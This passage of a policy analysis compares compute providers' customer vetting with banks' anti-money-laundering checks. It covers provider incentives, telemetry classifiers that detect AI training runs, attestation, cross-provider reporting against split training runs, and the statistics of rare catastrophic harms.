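When there are few providers, each one's failures matter more. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, a far larger share than a typical bank holds of deposits, so a flaw in its checks could affect much more of the market. The 2024 draft would have let resellers adopt their supplier's customer identification programme instead of writing their own. This would have saved small resellers money, but a customer who got past the supplier's checks could also have got past those of every reseller that adopted its programme.

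Large providers can also influence their regulator. Egan and Heim warned of regulatory capture, which is more likely when a few firms have most of the expertise. These firms can afford to comply with rules that would drive smaller competitors out of the market.

Vetting would give some providers information about their rivals. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, which both build competing models. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, it would have to tell them in general terms what the compute was for. A provider could also delay a competitor's project and claim to be acting out of caution. CoreWeave tells its investors that several hyperscalers are simultaneously its competitors, customers and partners. Banks seldom have this problem because they do not usually compete with the customers they check. A compute regime could reduce the danger by fixing the questions in advance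 and sending the most sensitive answers directly to the government.

### When the developer owns the chips

When Google or Meta trains a model on its own machines, the developer is also the compute provider, so no outside company can refuse the customer or check its figures. Google can do this in its own data centres, with chips equivalent to about five million H100s. About four million of these come from TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, which are the reason it ranks first among the owners that Epoch AI tracks. Meta relies mainly on Nvidia chips, but it also owns the machines on which it trains its models.

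The 2024 draft would have missed these training runs even if it had covered American companies. It defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, and an account as a formal business relationship, so a company's own research department would not have counted as a customer.

Banks also have dealings of their own, and US law requires checks on their conduct. Their AML programmes need independent testing, and government examiners inspect them. Separately, to limit favouritism, the Federal Reserve Act generally restricts a bank's loans and similar transactions with any one affiliated company to 10 percent of the bank's capital, and requires terms that the bank would offer an unaffiliated company.

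Self-dealing is a side issue in banks' anti-money-laundering work, though, because the launderers are usually customers. But some of the most capable AI models come from companies that supply their own compute. The 10 percent limit would not make sense for them, because a company that builds a data centre for its own research will use most of it. The rule about treating an affiliate like an unrelated company is more useful. Google's cloud business could keep the same records on Google's AI laboratory as it keeps on Anthropic, and show both to a regulator.

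Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem. They count a company as a compute provider even if it mainly supplies itself, and argue that it should not escape oversight by calling its use internal. They are right to include such companies, because otherwise developers who wanted to avoid checks would have a further reason to buy their own chips. But if Google reported on its own compute use, that would still be self-reporting, which providers' records were meant to check.

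They accept that a developer and a provider within one firm, or in a close partnership, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest remedies including extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, eventually, rules that guarantee enough independence. Providers could need a licence, which they would lose for breaking the rules.

They also suggest a registry that records every sale or transfer of advanced chips. Nvidia's sales records could confirm how many chips Meta had bought. For Google's own chips, the registry would need figures from Google or its manufacturers. Even a perfect count would reveal little about how a company used its chips. At 40 percent of top speed, five million H100-equivalents running for 90 days could perform

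$$5\times10^{6}\times10^{15}\times0.4\times7.78\times10^{6}\approx1.56\times10^{28}\ \text{FLOP},$$

enough for about 155 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The registry would show that Google could have trained a very large model, which nobody doubts.

When a company supplies its own compute, there is little reason to use an intermediary, and a government has to inspect the developer. The European and Californian laws already apply to such developers because the laws' thresholds do not depend on who owns the chips.

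### What a refusal would cost

The sixth premise of the argument for compute oversight was that the law can induce providers to do their job at a reasonable cost. A bank that closes the furniture importer's account loses some fees and a deposit, but it has thousands of other customers. A specialist AI cloud may get most of its business from one customer.

CoreWeave had revenue of $2.08 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with 45 percent coming from one customer and 20 percent from another, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). A year earlier, a single customer had accounted for 72 percent. CoreWeave had $24.9 billion of debt. Its net interest expense for the quarter was $536 million, and it lost $740 million. If it cut off its largest customer, it would still have to pay most of its bills for interest, leases and equipment. A bank would be in a similar position if nearly half of its income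 came from an importer it suspected of wrongdoing.

Future revenue is also at stake. At the end of March 2026, customers had committed to pay CoreWeave $98.8 billion for services it had not yet delivered, with three-quarters due within four years. The filing does not break this backlog down by customer, but Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that in November 2025 no customer made up more than 35 percent of the backlog, compared with 85 percent at the start of that year. The backlog was then $55.6 billion, so the largest customer could have accounted for up to $19.5 billion. CoreWeave is becoming less dependent on any one customer, but losing its largest would still do it severe damage.

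CoreWeave's customers also help pay for its growth. Intrator told analysts in November 2026 that customers paying in advance and hardware partners such as Nvidia would provide most of the capital the company needed for 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Borrowing elsewhere had become expensive, with some of the company's bonds yielding more than 16 percent. A provider that cuts off a customer who has paid in advance may have to return money it has already spent on chips.

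These figures overstate the cost of refusal when chips are scarce, because the provider can rent them to someone else. If it turned away the customer in the earlier example, who would have paid $43 million for 90 days, and found a replacement at the same price after two weeks, it would lose about $6.7 million. CoreWeave had far more demand than it could meet in August 2026, so it could probably have replaced a customer of this size fairly easily. Replacing one that provides 45 percent of its revenue would be much harder.

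The compute shortage may not last. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 percent of their value in about a month that autumn because investors worried about the debts of AI cloud companies. If demand fell, providers would have idle data centres and interest to pay, and they would find it hard to refuse a suspicious customer who had cash. A supervisor should therefore expect compliance to be worst during a slump, when chips are also cheapest for people who should not have them.

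### Providers that own part of their customers

The hyperscalers have many other sources of income and could survive the loss of any one AI developer. But several own part of the developers they supply. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A provider that reports such a customer risks losing both the customer's payments for compute and some of the value of its stake in the customer.

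Providers also give customers financial incentives. In March 2025 CoreWeave gave a "strategic customer" shares worth $350 million in connection with a contract for AI infrastructure. The filing does not name the customer, but CoreWeave had announced that month that OpenAI would receive shares of the same value. Nvidia supplies the providers with chips and helps finance them, so it too benefits when they keep renting out chips.

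A provider that owns shares in a developer has some reasons to be careful. A disaster caused by the developer's model could wipe out the investment, and an investor often knows more about a company's plans than a landlord does. These reasons are more likely to lead the provider to raise concerns privately with the developer than to report it to the government.

American law mostly prevents this conflict in banking by restricting banks' ownership of commercial companies. The compute market developed without such a rule, so the providers that could most easily afford to refuse a leading developer often own part of one, while specialist clouds depend on a few developers for revenue.

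Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, if necessary through antitrust law. When they made this suggestion, US and British competition authorities were already looking into some of these partnerships. Limits would make providers more independent, but they could also leave some developers with no outside provider. The partnerships help to pay for data centres, and a developer that could no longer have such a partnership might build its own data centres instead.

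A government could instead take the hardest decisions away from providers by having them hand over their records and letting officials decide whether to stop a customer. A provider under an order can tell its customer that it had no choice, and if the order binds every provider, it need not fear losing the business to a more lenient competitor. This would not help if the provider falsified the records, so someone would still have to inspect them.

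### Refusing the wrong customers

Banks have kept profitable customers who laundered money while closing the accounts of refugees and pensioners. The penalties in the 2024 draft could have encouraged compute providers to do the same. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the civil penalty at up to $250,000 per violation and complained that the draft did not say how much checking a provider had to do to avoid it.

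Even if the whole $120 a year from the customer with the $10-a-month web server were profit, the provider would do better to refuse anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $250,000 penalty. That would rule out many harmless customers from countries with a bad reputation. For the customer with the $43 million bill, the same penalty would be less than 1 percent of the price.

The statute behind the draft also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher, which here would be $86 million. But a provider that made a 25 percent profit on the contract would earn about $11 million, so it would still expect to gain from serving the customer if it thought the chance of the full penalty was below one in eight. The same law could therefore make a provider too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones.

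Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid most of the harm to small customers, because providers would not have to check them. Above the threshold, unknown start-ups are the most likely to suffer from excessive caution. If chips are sold out, a provider can refuse a start-up with an unusual owner and rent the same chips to a famous company, losing almost no revenue. Shortages therefore make it cheaper to refuse harmless customers as well as dangerous ones, which would benefit established developers.

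Losing a project is less serious than losing a bank account, but a start-up that cannot rent 10,000 chips from one provider may be unable to rent them elsewhere, especially if providers share warnings about customers. The start-up would need to know that it had been refused for regulatory reasons and have a way to challenge the decision. Heim and colleagues say that any power to cut off developers should come with an appeal process.

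As a small safeguard, the 2024 draft would have required each provider to tell Commerce every year how often it had refused to open an account and how often it had been unable to verify a foreign customer. A regulator could have used these totals to identify unusually strict providers and then checked a sample of their refusals, though the totals would not have shown how many of the refused customers were harmless.

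## What a bank can see and what a compute provider can see

A provider needs evidence before it refuses or reports a customer, and a regulator needs evidence to judge whether the refusal was fair. A bank can read every payment its customer makes, but it rarely sees the crime connected to them. Compute providers normally don't look at a customer's code, data or model, though they can measure how heavily the customer uses its chips.

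### Payments without the crime

Suppose the furniture importer receives $80,000 from a company in Dubai and sends $75,000 to a supplier in Vietnam two days later. Its bank knows the amounts, the times, the names on the other accounts and often a stated purpose, such as "invoice 214". It can compare the payments with earlier ones and with what the importer said about its business. But other banks hold the records of where the Dubai company got the money and what the Vietnamese supplier does with it. The bank also can't see whether anyone shipped any furniture. If the money came from selling drugs, the sale took place before the money reached the bank, perhaps in another country.

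*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes how banks search these records. Software raises an alarm about a transaction, an account or a customer, and an employee either dismisses the alarm or reports it to the government. Traditional software applies fixed rules, which are easy to understand but inefficient, and more than 98 percent of the alarms can be false.

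Banks also get little feedback on the reports they file, so they have trouble learning which of their suspicions were right. Researchers who want to build better software face a similar problem. In a Chilean study of false invoicing that Jensen and Iosifidis review, the researchers knew whether a firm was fraudulent for only 1,692 of 582,161 firms.

### What a provider records

To learn what compute providers record, Heim and colleagues talked to people in the industry and read the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The table is based on their account.

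| Records | Examples | Do providers collect them? | What they can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines work together, and roughly on what kind of job |
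| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | How much compute the customer actually used |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | What the customer is making |

The billing records are the hardest to falsify, because even a customer who gives a false name can't use 10,000 chips unless the provider assigns them.

Providers keep the other technical records for ordinary business reasons, such as finding faults and making good use of expensive hardware. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) describes how to turn raw readings from working GPUs, the most common AI chips, into a summary of each job. The summary shows whether calculation or memory limits the job's speed, how evenly the job uses its chips and how steadily it runs. An operator can use it to decide where to place a job. In the EU, data centres with at least 500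 kilowatts of computing equipment must also report their energy use and incoming and outgoing data traffic, but only for the whole site.

The earlier estimate of 3×10^25 FLOP for a customer with 10,000 chips assumed that the chips ran at 40 percent of top speed. With machine records, the provider can measure the actual percentage. If the chips averaged 25 percent, the total falls to 1.9×10^25 FLOP. Power consumption is a rougher guide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

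A customer's compute total, even if accurate, combines all of its jobs. A total of 3×10^25 FLOP could be one model at three times the EU threshold or four models each below it. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to know what kind of jobs the customer ran and which chips worked on each.

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to be recognisable because it uses thousands of chips, keeps them about equally busy for weeks and sends data between them in regular patterns, but exchanges little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with the internet constantly.

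Other signals are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the precision of the numbers in a calculation is an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because some developers train large models with low-precision numbers. It finds more promise in monitoring the chips' memory, since training repeatedly changes the model's weights, and estimates that this monitoring could become feasible in less than three years.

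Egan and Heim wanted providers to compare a customer's declared plans with its actual use. Heim and colleagues would have software make the comparison and the provider's staff follow up when the plans and use don't match or the software can't tell whether they match.

### Four roles that need different information

These records also determine how well providers could do the four jobs that Heim and colleagues propose for them: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

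Security requires the least knowledge of what a customer is doing. The provider guards the building, updates the machines' basic software and keeps customers' work separate. The authors think a careful provider and customer can together stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government.

Record keeping means storing information and producing it when the law requires. The paper describes it as highly feasible, since providers already have most of the information.

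Verification is more active, because the provider has to check whether the customer's claims are true. It can check claims about the type and size of a large workload, but not claims about the data or safety tests.

Enforcement has a similar limit. A provider can easily close an account, but it can't block a particular model without seeing what runs on its machines. If a customer offers ten models and one turns out to be dangerous, the provider may have to shut down all ten or rely on the customer to remove the right one. A bank, by contrast, can block a single payment and leave the account open.

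### Experiments on telling training from inference

The evidence that Heim and colleagues had in 2024 was encouraging, but it came from conditions somewhat unlike those a compute provider would face. Researchers had trained a classifier on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. However, researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would vary more. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report every suspicious result to a regulator.

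Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect whether a chip is training a model, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Once a second, they collected nine readings that the chips provide automatically, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't expose the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

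The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other workloads as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

The classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data-centre chip and tested it on another, it was consistently more than 90 percent accurate, but its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50 percent when they trained it on a consumer card. A provider would therefore need to train it on examples from hardware like its own. The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, so the results are weak evidence about a cluster of 10,000 chips.

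Even a false alarm rate of about 3 percent can produce mostly false alarms if the provider checks many jobs. Suppose 20 customers are training models but declared a different use. If the provider checks 100,000 jobs, the classifier will find nearly all 20, but it will also flag about 3,060 harmless jobs. More than 99 percent of the alarms would be false, which is no better than the figure for banks.

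If the provider checks only the 1,000 largest jobs, and these include the same 20, it will get about 50 alarms, of which 30 are false. Its staff could follow up all 50 by asking the customers what they were doing and comparing their answers with the usage data. This supports Heim and colleagues' advice to rule out the vast majority of jobs by size before classifying any. Following up would also help the provider learn when its classifier was wrong, which a bank can seldom do.

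Software on the machine collects Rahman and Tajdari's readings, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. This matters less when a provider is checking its customer than when a government is checking Google or Meta, which train models on their own machines. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried a measurement that an inspector could make independently. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second.

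In one study, a classifier using 930 five-second recordings of a chip's power signal separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was that the signal became quieter while the chip updated the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step. The study's main weakness is that it used only one chip. An inspector would also need access to the hardware, and probably a continuing presence at the site.

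A meter on a data centre's main power supply would be easier to install. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips all calculate, exchange results and then calculate again, about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

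At that false alarm rate, a meter that made a separate decision every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested decisions based on a whole day of readings, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari's power data came from a simulation, not a real data centre, and other computing with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms. They do cite some support from real data centres, a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. Customers may also disguise their workloads, which would make classification harder.

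These methods could also become less effective as training and inference become more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that classification works only as long as the two leave different traces. For example, a meter designed to detect chips working in step would probably miss much of the activity in reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over what providers can monitor

In April 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". It said that providers could not know when a customer was training an AI model unless the customer told them. It added that even a provider that could inspect the software would probably lack staff who could judge whether a model met the government's technical conditions. A month earlier, Heim and colleagues had concluded that providers already held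 enough data to recognise large training runs and estimate their size.

The coalition and Heim and colleagues disagree partly because they had different companies in mind. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized, and some are web hosts or domain registrars. A company that rents out a web server for $10 a month has little reason to study how its customer uses the processor. Heim and colleagues were interested in companies with large AI clusters. They learned from six interviews with commercial providers that such companies often already collect detailed usage data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

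The two sides also meant different things by monitoring. The coalition meant examining the software on a provider's servers, which Heim and colleagues agree providers normally can't do. Their own claim is about measuring quantities such as chip-hours, power and network traffic.

The coalition had a strong case against the wording of the draft rule. The rule would have required providers to report the training of large models whose abilities could help in cyberattacks, but a provider can't tell what a model can do from invoices or power readings. If the technical conditions that Commerce left for later had included a compute threshold, a provider could have used its billing records to find the few customers capable of reaching it.

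But the coalition went too far in saying that providers have no way of knowing when a customer trains a model. If a provider rents 10,000 linked chips to a well-known AI developer for three months, and the chips stay busy while exchanging little data with the internet, the provider has good reason to believe that the developer is training a model. Under the draft's broad definition of knowledge, the provider would not have needed proof.

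Providers can also have data without using it for oversight. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article from a US think tank, accepts that providers probably collect some information about their largest customers, but considers this "informal awareness" insufficient without a duty to verify and report. Export controls may lead some providers to look more closely. Morgan Lewis' *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's advice to data-centre operators, recommends monitoring customers' activity and their use of infrastructure over time.

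Sometimes no single company has all the records. The coalition notes that a reseller may hold the customer's name and payment details while another company owns the hardware. The owner could then see a large training run without knowing who was behind it, and the reseller would know the customer but have no access to the power and network data. A rule for compute providers would have to specify which company must combine this information.

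### Confidential computing

Providers generally avoid looking at customers' code and data because their contracts and internal rules forbid it, except in special cases such as a legal order. Confidential computing would make looking much harder. It uses a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a chip that can work on data that remains encrypted everywhere else. The provider controls the rest of the machine but should not be able to read what is inside this area. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors have one, and providers increasingly offer it to customers.

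If bank customers could hide the amounts and recipients of their payments in this way, banks would have little left to monitor. Compute providers would lose much less, because they don't normally read the contents of customers' workloads. They would still know what each customer ordered, how long it used the chips and how much power the chips drew.

The same technology could give a regulator new information through a process called attestation. Before a program starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the chip's own secret key. The regulator checks the signature using information from the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already approved. If the approved program runs a safety test on a model and releases only the score and a fingerprint of the model, the regulator can trust the score without seeing the model's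 weights, and can later check that the developer is selling the same model.

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use such methods to prove that they ran a particular test, what result they got, or whether they used a particular dataset. Developers have not yet fully tested these methods in commercial data centres, and one method for verifying training data still requires the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. *Beyond Training* rates proof that inference took place in a protected area as "near-term". The hardware can provide this proof, but the interfaces customers use to access AI models don't yet offer it.

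Proving that a program ran is easier than proving that no other program did. A developer might show that 9,000 of its chips ran approved software while using another 1,000 for something else. Billing records can help. If the developer rented 21.6 million chip-hours and can account for 21 million of them, only 600,000 remain unexplained. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that is enough for about 9×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a proposed chip security system that could use this kind of accounting to prove that certain operations did not take place, although its design is still at an early stage.

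Banks have nothing as reliable. The furniture importer can show its bank an invoice and shipping papers, but the bank still has to judge whether they are genuine.

### Why a large run may be harmless

Two customers could each rent 10,000 chips for 90 days, one to train a general language model and the other to train a model on the genetic sequences of viruses. Their invoices could be identical and their power use very similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a provider could not have checked which customer it applied to without access to their code or data.

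Even with full access, a compute provider could not be sure how dangerous a model is. Developers themselves test a finished model to find out what it can do. A provider's staff who read the training code would know less than the developers and would have few past disasters for comparison.

To connect money with a crime, a bank needs information about events outside the bank, which the customer has every reason to hide. In the case of a training run, the developer usually has the information the compute provider lacks and can often demonstrate it, for example by letting an inspector test the model. A provider's alert is therefore most useful as a reason for officials to question the developer.

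Collecting more information would create its own risks. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist government monitoring even if it exposes nothing private. They propose that monitoring built into chips check only whether developers are plausibly training models for their stated purpose. It could record whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold, or take snapshots of the model's weights, but should not record the training data.

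Recording whether a training run exceeds a threshold reveals little, but a snapshot of the weights is a copy of the developer's most valuable asset. If a government stored such snapshots, thieves could steal the weights from the government as well as from the developer.

Physical measurements can also reveal more than a regulator needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A slow meter for the whole building probably carries less of this risk than a probe on each chip, so a regulator should have a specific reason to ask for finer measurements.

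### One customer with several providers

Besides comparing reports in a financial intelligence unit, governments can connect what different banks know about a chain of payments in other ways. US law lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. FinCEN can also send the names of suspects to thousands of institutions and ask which have dealt with those people.

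Compute providers already exchange some information to prevent fraud, according to Heim and colleagues, but nobody adds up the compute a customer gets from all its providers. Using several providers is usually innocent. Copenhagen Economics' *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025) counts more than 100 suppliers of compute for generative AI and finds that buyers often use several sources.

Someone has to combine several providers' records to find a developer that splits one model's training among them and reports nothing. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report every sufficiently large job to each other or to a central body, along with technical details such as the number of chips and the network traffic. The reports could use a code instead of the customer's name. The paper argues that this system could probably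 detect customers who split a training run to stay below a threshold.

The conclusion comes from working through possible scenarios, not from a trial with real providers, and it rests on the assumption that fewer than ten providers can train the leading models. This is compatible with the count of more than 100 suppliers, since most of those are too small to train such models. All of the largest providers would have to take part, because otherwise a customer could do the unreported share of its training with one that didn't.

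Every provider has to use the same code for the same customer, or the totals will be wrong. Providers could calculate the code from the customer's US tax number with a standard formula, but a computer could try all billion possible nine-digit numbers and discover who the customer was. It would be safer for a central body to issue the codes. Subsidiaries have their own tax numbers, so the body would also need to know which companies have the same owner. The total would still be an upper limit for any one model, because a customer may be training several.

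Direct sharing between providers could also conflict with antitrust law. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft regularly told each other who was renting their chips, how many and until when, they could use the information to keep prices high or avoid competing for each other's customers. Having few providers makes a sharing scheme practical, but it also increases this danger and therefore the legal risk. Heim and colleagues mention the antitrust problem but don't work out what the law would allow.

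Providers could avoid most of this problem by reporting only to a government body, as banks do when they file suspicious activity reports. The body could add up the figures and contact the developer itself. It should be careful about what it tells the providers. If a provider has supplied 4×10^24 FLOP and learns that its customer has exceeded 10^25, it can work out that more than half of the customer's compute came from elsewhere.

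Customers can also rent from providers in several countries. The Egmont Group helps financial intelligence units exchange information across borders, but reports on foreign compute customers could conflict with privacy law. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. A report on a French developer that rents American chips would go to the French government first. This could work between allies, but not for a developer whose government refuses to share information.

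## Preventing rare future harm instead of tracing past crime

A drug dealer has to sell drugs before there is any money to launder. If his bank reports him, the police can look for the drugs and the buyers, and a court can eventually decide whether the bank was right. A compute provider that reported a training run would usually be warning about something that had not happened and might never happen. The gravest harms people fear from AI, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, would come after training had ended, and they have few or no precedents. Compute providers therefore know less than banks about what to look for, and governments have less chance of learning whether their rules work.

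### What past crimes teach a bank

Levi and Reuter's review *Money Laundering* (2006) reports that in Operation Greenback, an undercover investigation in southern Florida, US authorities found drug dealers' couriers taking cash into banks in amounts just under $10,000. Bank staff now learn to watch for repeated deposits of $9,500 because criminals have made them.

Governments regularly meet to compare the methods launderers use, but Levi and Reuter knew of no systematic study of how criminals turn their income into usable assets. Banks still have many real cases to learn from, whereas nobody has a case of a developer who rented chips, trained a model and caused a catastrophe with it, so nobody knows what that customer's order or ownership would look like.

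Egan and Heim's list of high-risk profiles mostly describes customers with something to hide, such as an unclear source of money, but a dangerous developer may have nothing to hide. Training a large model is legal, and the company may believe its model is safe. The harm could come from a thief who steals the weights, or from the model doing something its developer never intended. A bank mainly needs to find out whether what its customer says is true, but a compute provider could confirm this and still have a customer with a dangerous model.

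For such customers, a duty to report suspicions would achieve little. A duty to report every training run above a certain size would work better, because it doesn't depend on the provider suspecting anyone.

### False alarms when the guilty are rare

Suppose a bank has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to launderers. Its software flags 95 percent of the launderers and, by mistake, 1 percent of everyone else. That makes 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so the chance that a flagged customer is a launderer is

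$$\frac{950}{950+9990}\approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 percent. The software is quite accurate, but there are 999 innocent customers for every launderer, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts.

A second check can help a lot if it uses different information. If bank staff reviewed the 10,940 flagged accounts with the same accuracy as the software, about 900 launderers and 100 innocent customers would remain flagged, so 90 percent of the alerts would be correct. In practice, the staff look at many of the same transactions as the software, so they probably repeat some of its mistakes.

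Now suppose that compute providers have 300 large customers, one of whom is dangerous. The same test would flag about three harmless customers and probably the dangerous one, and officials could investigate all four. If a dangerous customer appeared only once in ten years, there would be about 30 false alarms for each real one. That ratio is worse than the bank's, but because there are so few customers, officials would have only about three false alarms a year to investigate.

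A compute provider would struggle to measure the accuracy of a test for dangerous developers, because it has no past catastrophes to try the test on. A bank can try its software on the accounts of convicted launderers, although it can't learn from this whether the software would catch the kinds of launderers who were never caught. Researchers were able to measure the error rates of their workload classifiers because they could run as many training jobs as they liked, but those classifiers only detect training, which is usually harmless.

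### What a clean record proves

Suppose 100 large customers rent chips for three years and no disaster follows. That is 300 customer-years without a disaster. If each customer has the same probability *p* of causing one in any year, and the customers are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. It falls to 5 percent when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

Statisticians call 1 percent per customer per year the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would be quite surprising. But the record is compatible with any lower rate, and a rate just under 1 percent among 100 customers would mean almost one disaster a year on average.

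Dividing three by the number of customer-years without a disaster gives a rough upper bound on the yearly risk per customer. To bring that bound down to one in 10,000, a government would need 30,000 disaster-free customer-years, or three centuries of records from 100 customers. This assumes the risk stays the same, although models keep getting more capable. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Anyone arguing that it is high or low needs other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

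It is just as difficult to tell whether oversight works. Suppose that there would be one disaster in every 1,000 customer-years without oversight, and that oversight would halve this rate. With 100 customers, the chance of a decade without a disaster would be 37 percent without oversight and 61 percent with it. Such a decade would be only 1.6 times as likely with oversight, so it would be weak evidence that the oversight worked. Researchers still disagree about how much bank rules achieve even though laundering happens constantly, so counting much rarer disasters would not settle whether oversight works.

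A government could instead count reports or refused customers, but those numbers measure how busy the providers are. The counts would rise if providers became more careful, but also if they accused customers more carelessly.

### When one miss is enough

The harm from laundering adds up over many cases. If 1,000 launderers each try to move $1 million and banks stop half of them, criminals have $500 million less to spend. Some harms from rented compute add up the same way. A foreign army that cannot legally buy American chips gains a little from every cluster it rents, so stopping half of these rentals prevents roughly half of the harm, unless the army finds the same chips elsewhere.

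With a pandemic, a single miss could be enough. Let *k* groups try to cause a disaster with rented chips, let providers stop each group with probability *d*, and let each group that gets through succeed with probability *h*. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-\left[1-(1-d)h\right]^k.$$

If ten groups each try to cause a disaster and every group that gets through succeeds, a 50 percent chance of stopping each group, independently of the others, reduces the chance of a disaster only from 100 to 99.9 percent. A 90 percent chance of stopping each group still leaves a 65 percent chance of a disaster.

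Imperfect checks can still help prevent catastrophes, because causing one is difficult and most attempts would probably fail for other reasons. If ten groups each have a 1 percent chance of success, stopping half of them reduces the overall chance of a disaster from 9.6 to 4.9 percent, which is almost as good as the result for laundering. Imperfect checks lose their value only when there are many attempts and each would probably succeed.

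The share of dangerous attempts that providers stop still matters. Governments recover less than 5 percent of laundered money, and a compute regime that stopped only 5 percent of such attempts would achieve little, however rare they were.

### The hijackers' bank accounts

Banks have some experience trying to prevent rare future crimes, because governments also use anti-money-laundering (AML) rules against terrorism. A terrorist may pay for an attack out of a salary or honest donations, so there may be no earlier crime for the bank to detect. In 2004 the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks, published a detailed study of how well this use of the rules had worked.

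*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, a staff appendix to the study, puts the plot's cost at between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. About $130,000 arrived by wire transfer from the United Arab Emirates and Germany. The largest transfer, of $70,000, went from Dubai to a joint account in Florida in September 2000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot from abroad, was displeased because he thought the amount would alert the security services. The sender was not worried, because he worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and knew that such companies often transferred sums like that. He had no trouble with this transfer or any of the others.

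The 9/11 hijackers opened accounts at American banks in their real names. They typically made a large deposit followed by many small withdrawals and card payments, as foreign students often do. One branch refused to cash a cheque for one of them because his identity documents showed different addresses, and the bank told its staff to watch the account for possible fraud. No bank filed a suspicious activity report. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the chapter on banks in the 9/11 Commission's staff study, concludes that none should have, even with hindsight. AML controls were designed to detect large sums of doubtful origin, and the hijackers had no need to disguise where their money came from.

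After the September 11 attacks, the FBI looked for patterns in the hijackers' banking. The hijackers had arrived at banks in groups, described themselves as students, received transfers from the Emirates and spent much of their money on flying lessons and air fares. This profile might have caught another group planning the same attack, but the 9/11 Commission's staff expected the next plot to look entirely different. A consortium of the largest American banks then spent two years working with government investigators on a general profile of terrorist customers, and concluded that no such profile could be built.

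The banks and investigators had 19 known terrorists and complete records of their accounts to study, but a government that tried to write a profile of a dangerous AI developer would have nothing comparable.

A poor profile can also do harm. The staff feared that banks without useful warning signs would profile customers by religion, ethnicity or country of origin, which would burden many innocent people and find hardly any terrorists. Compute providers could make the same mistake if they had little information beyond a customer's ties to a country of concern. Those ties are relevant to export controls, which target countries, but are much weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

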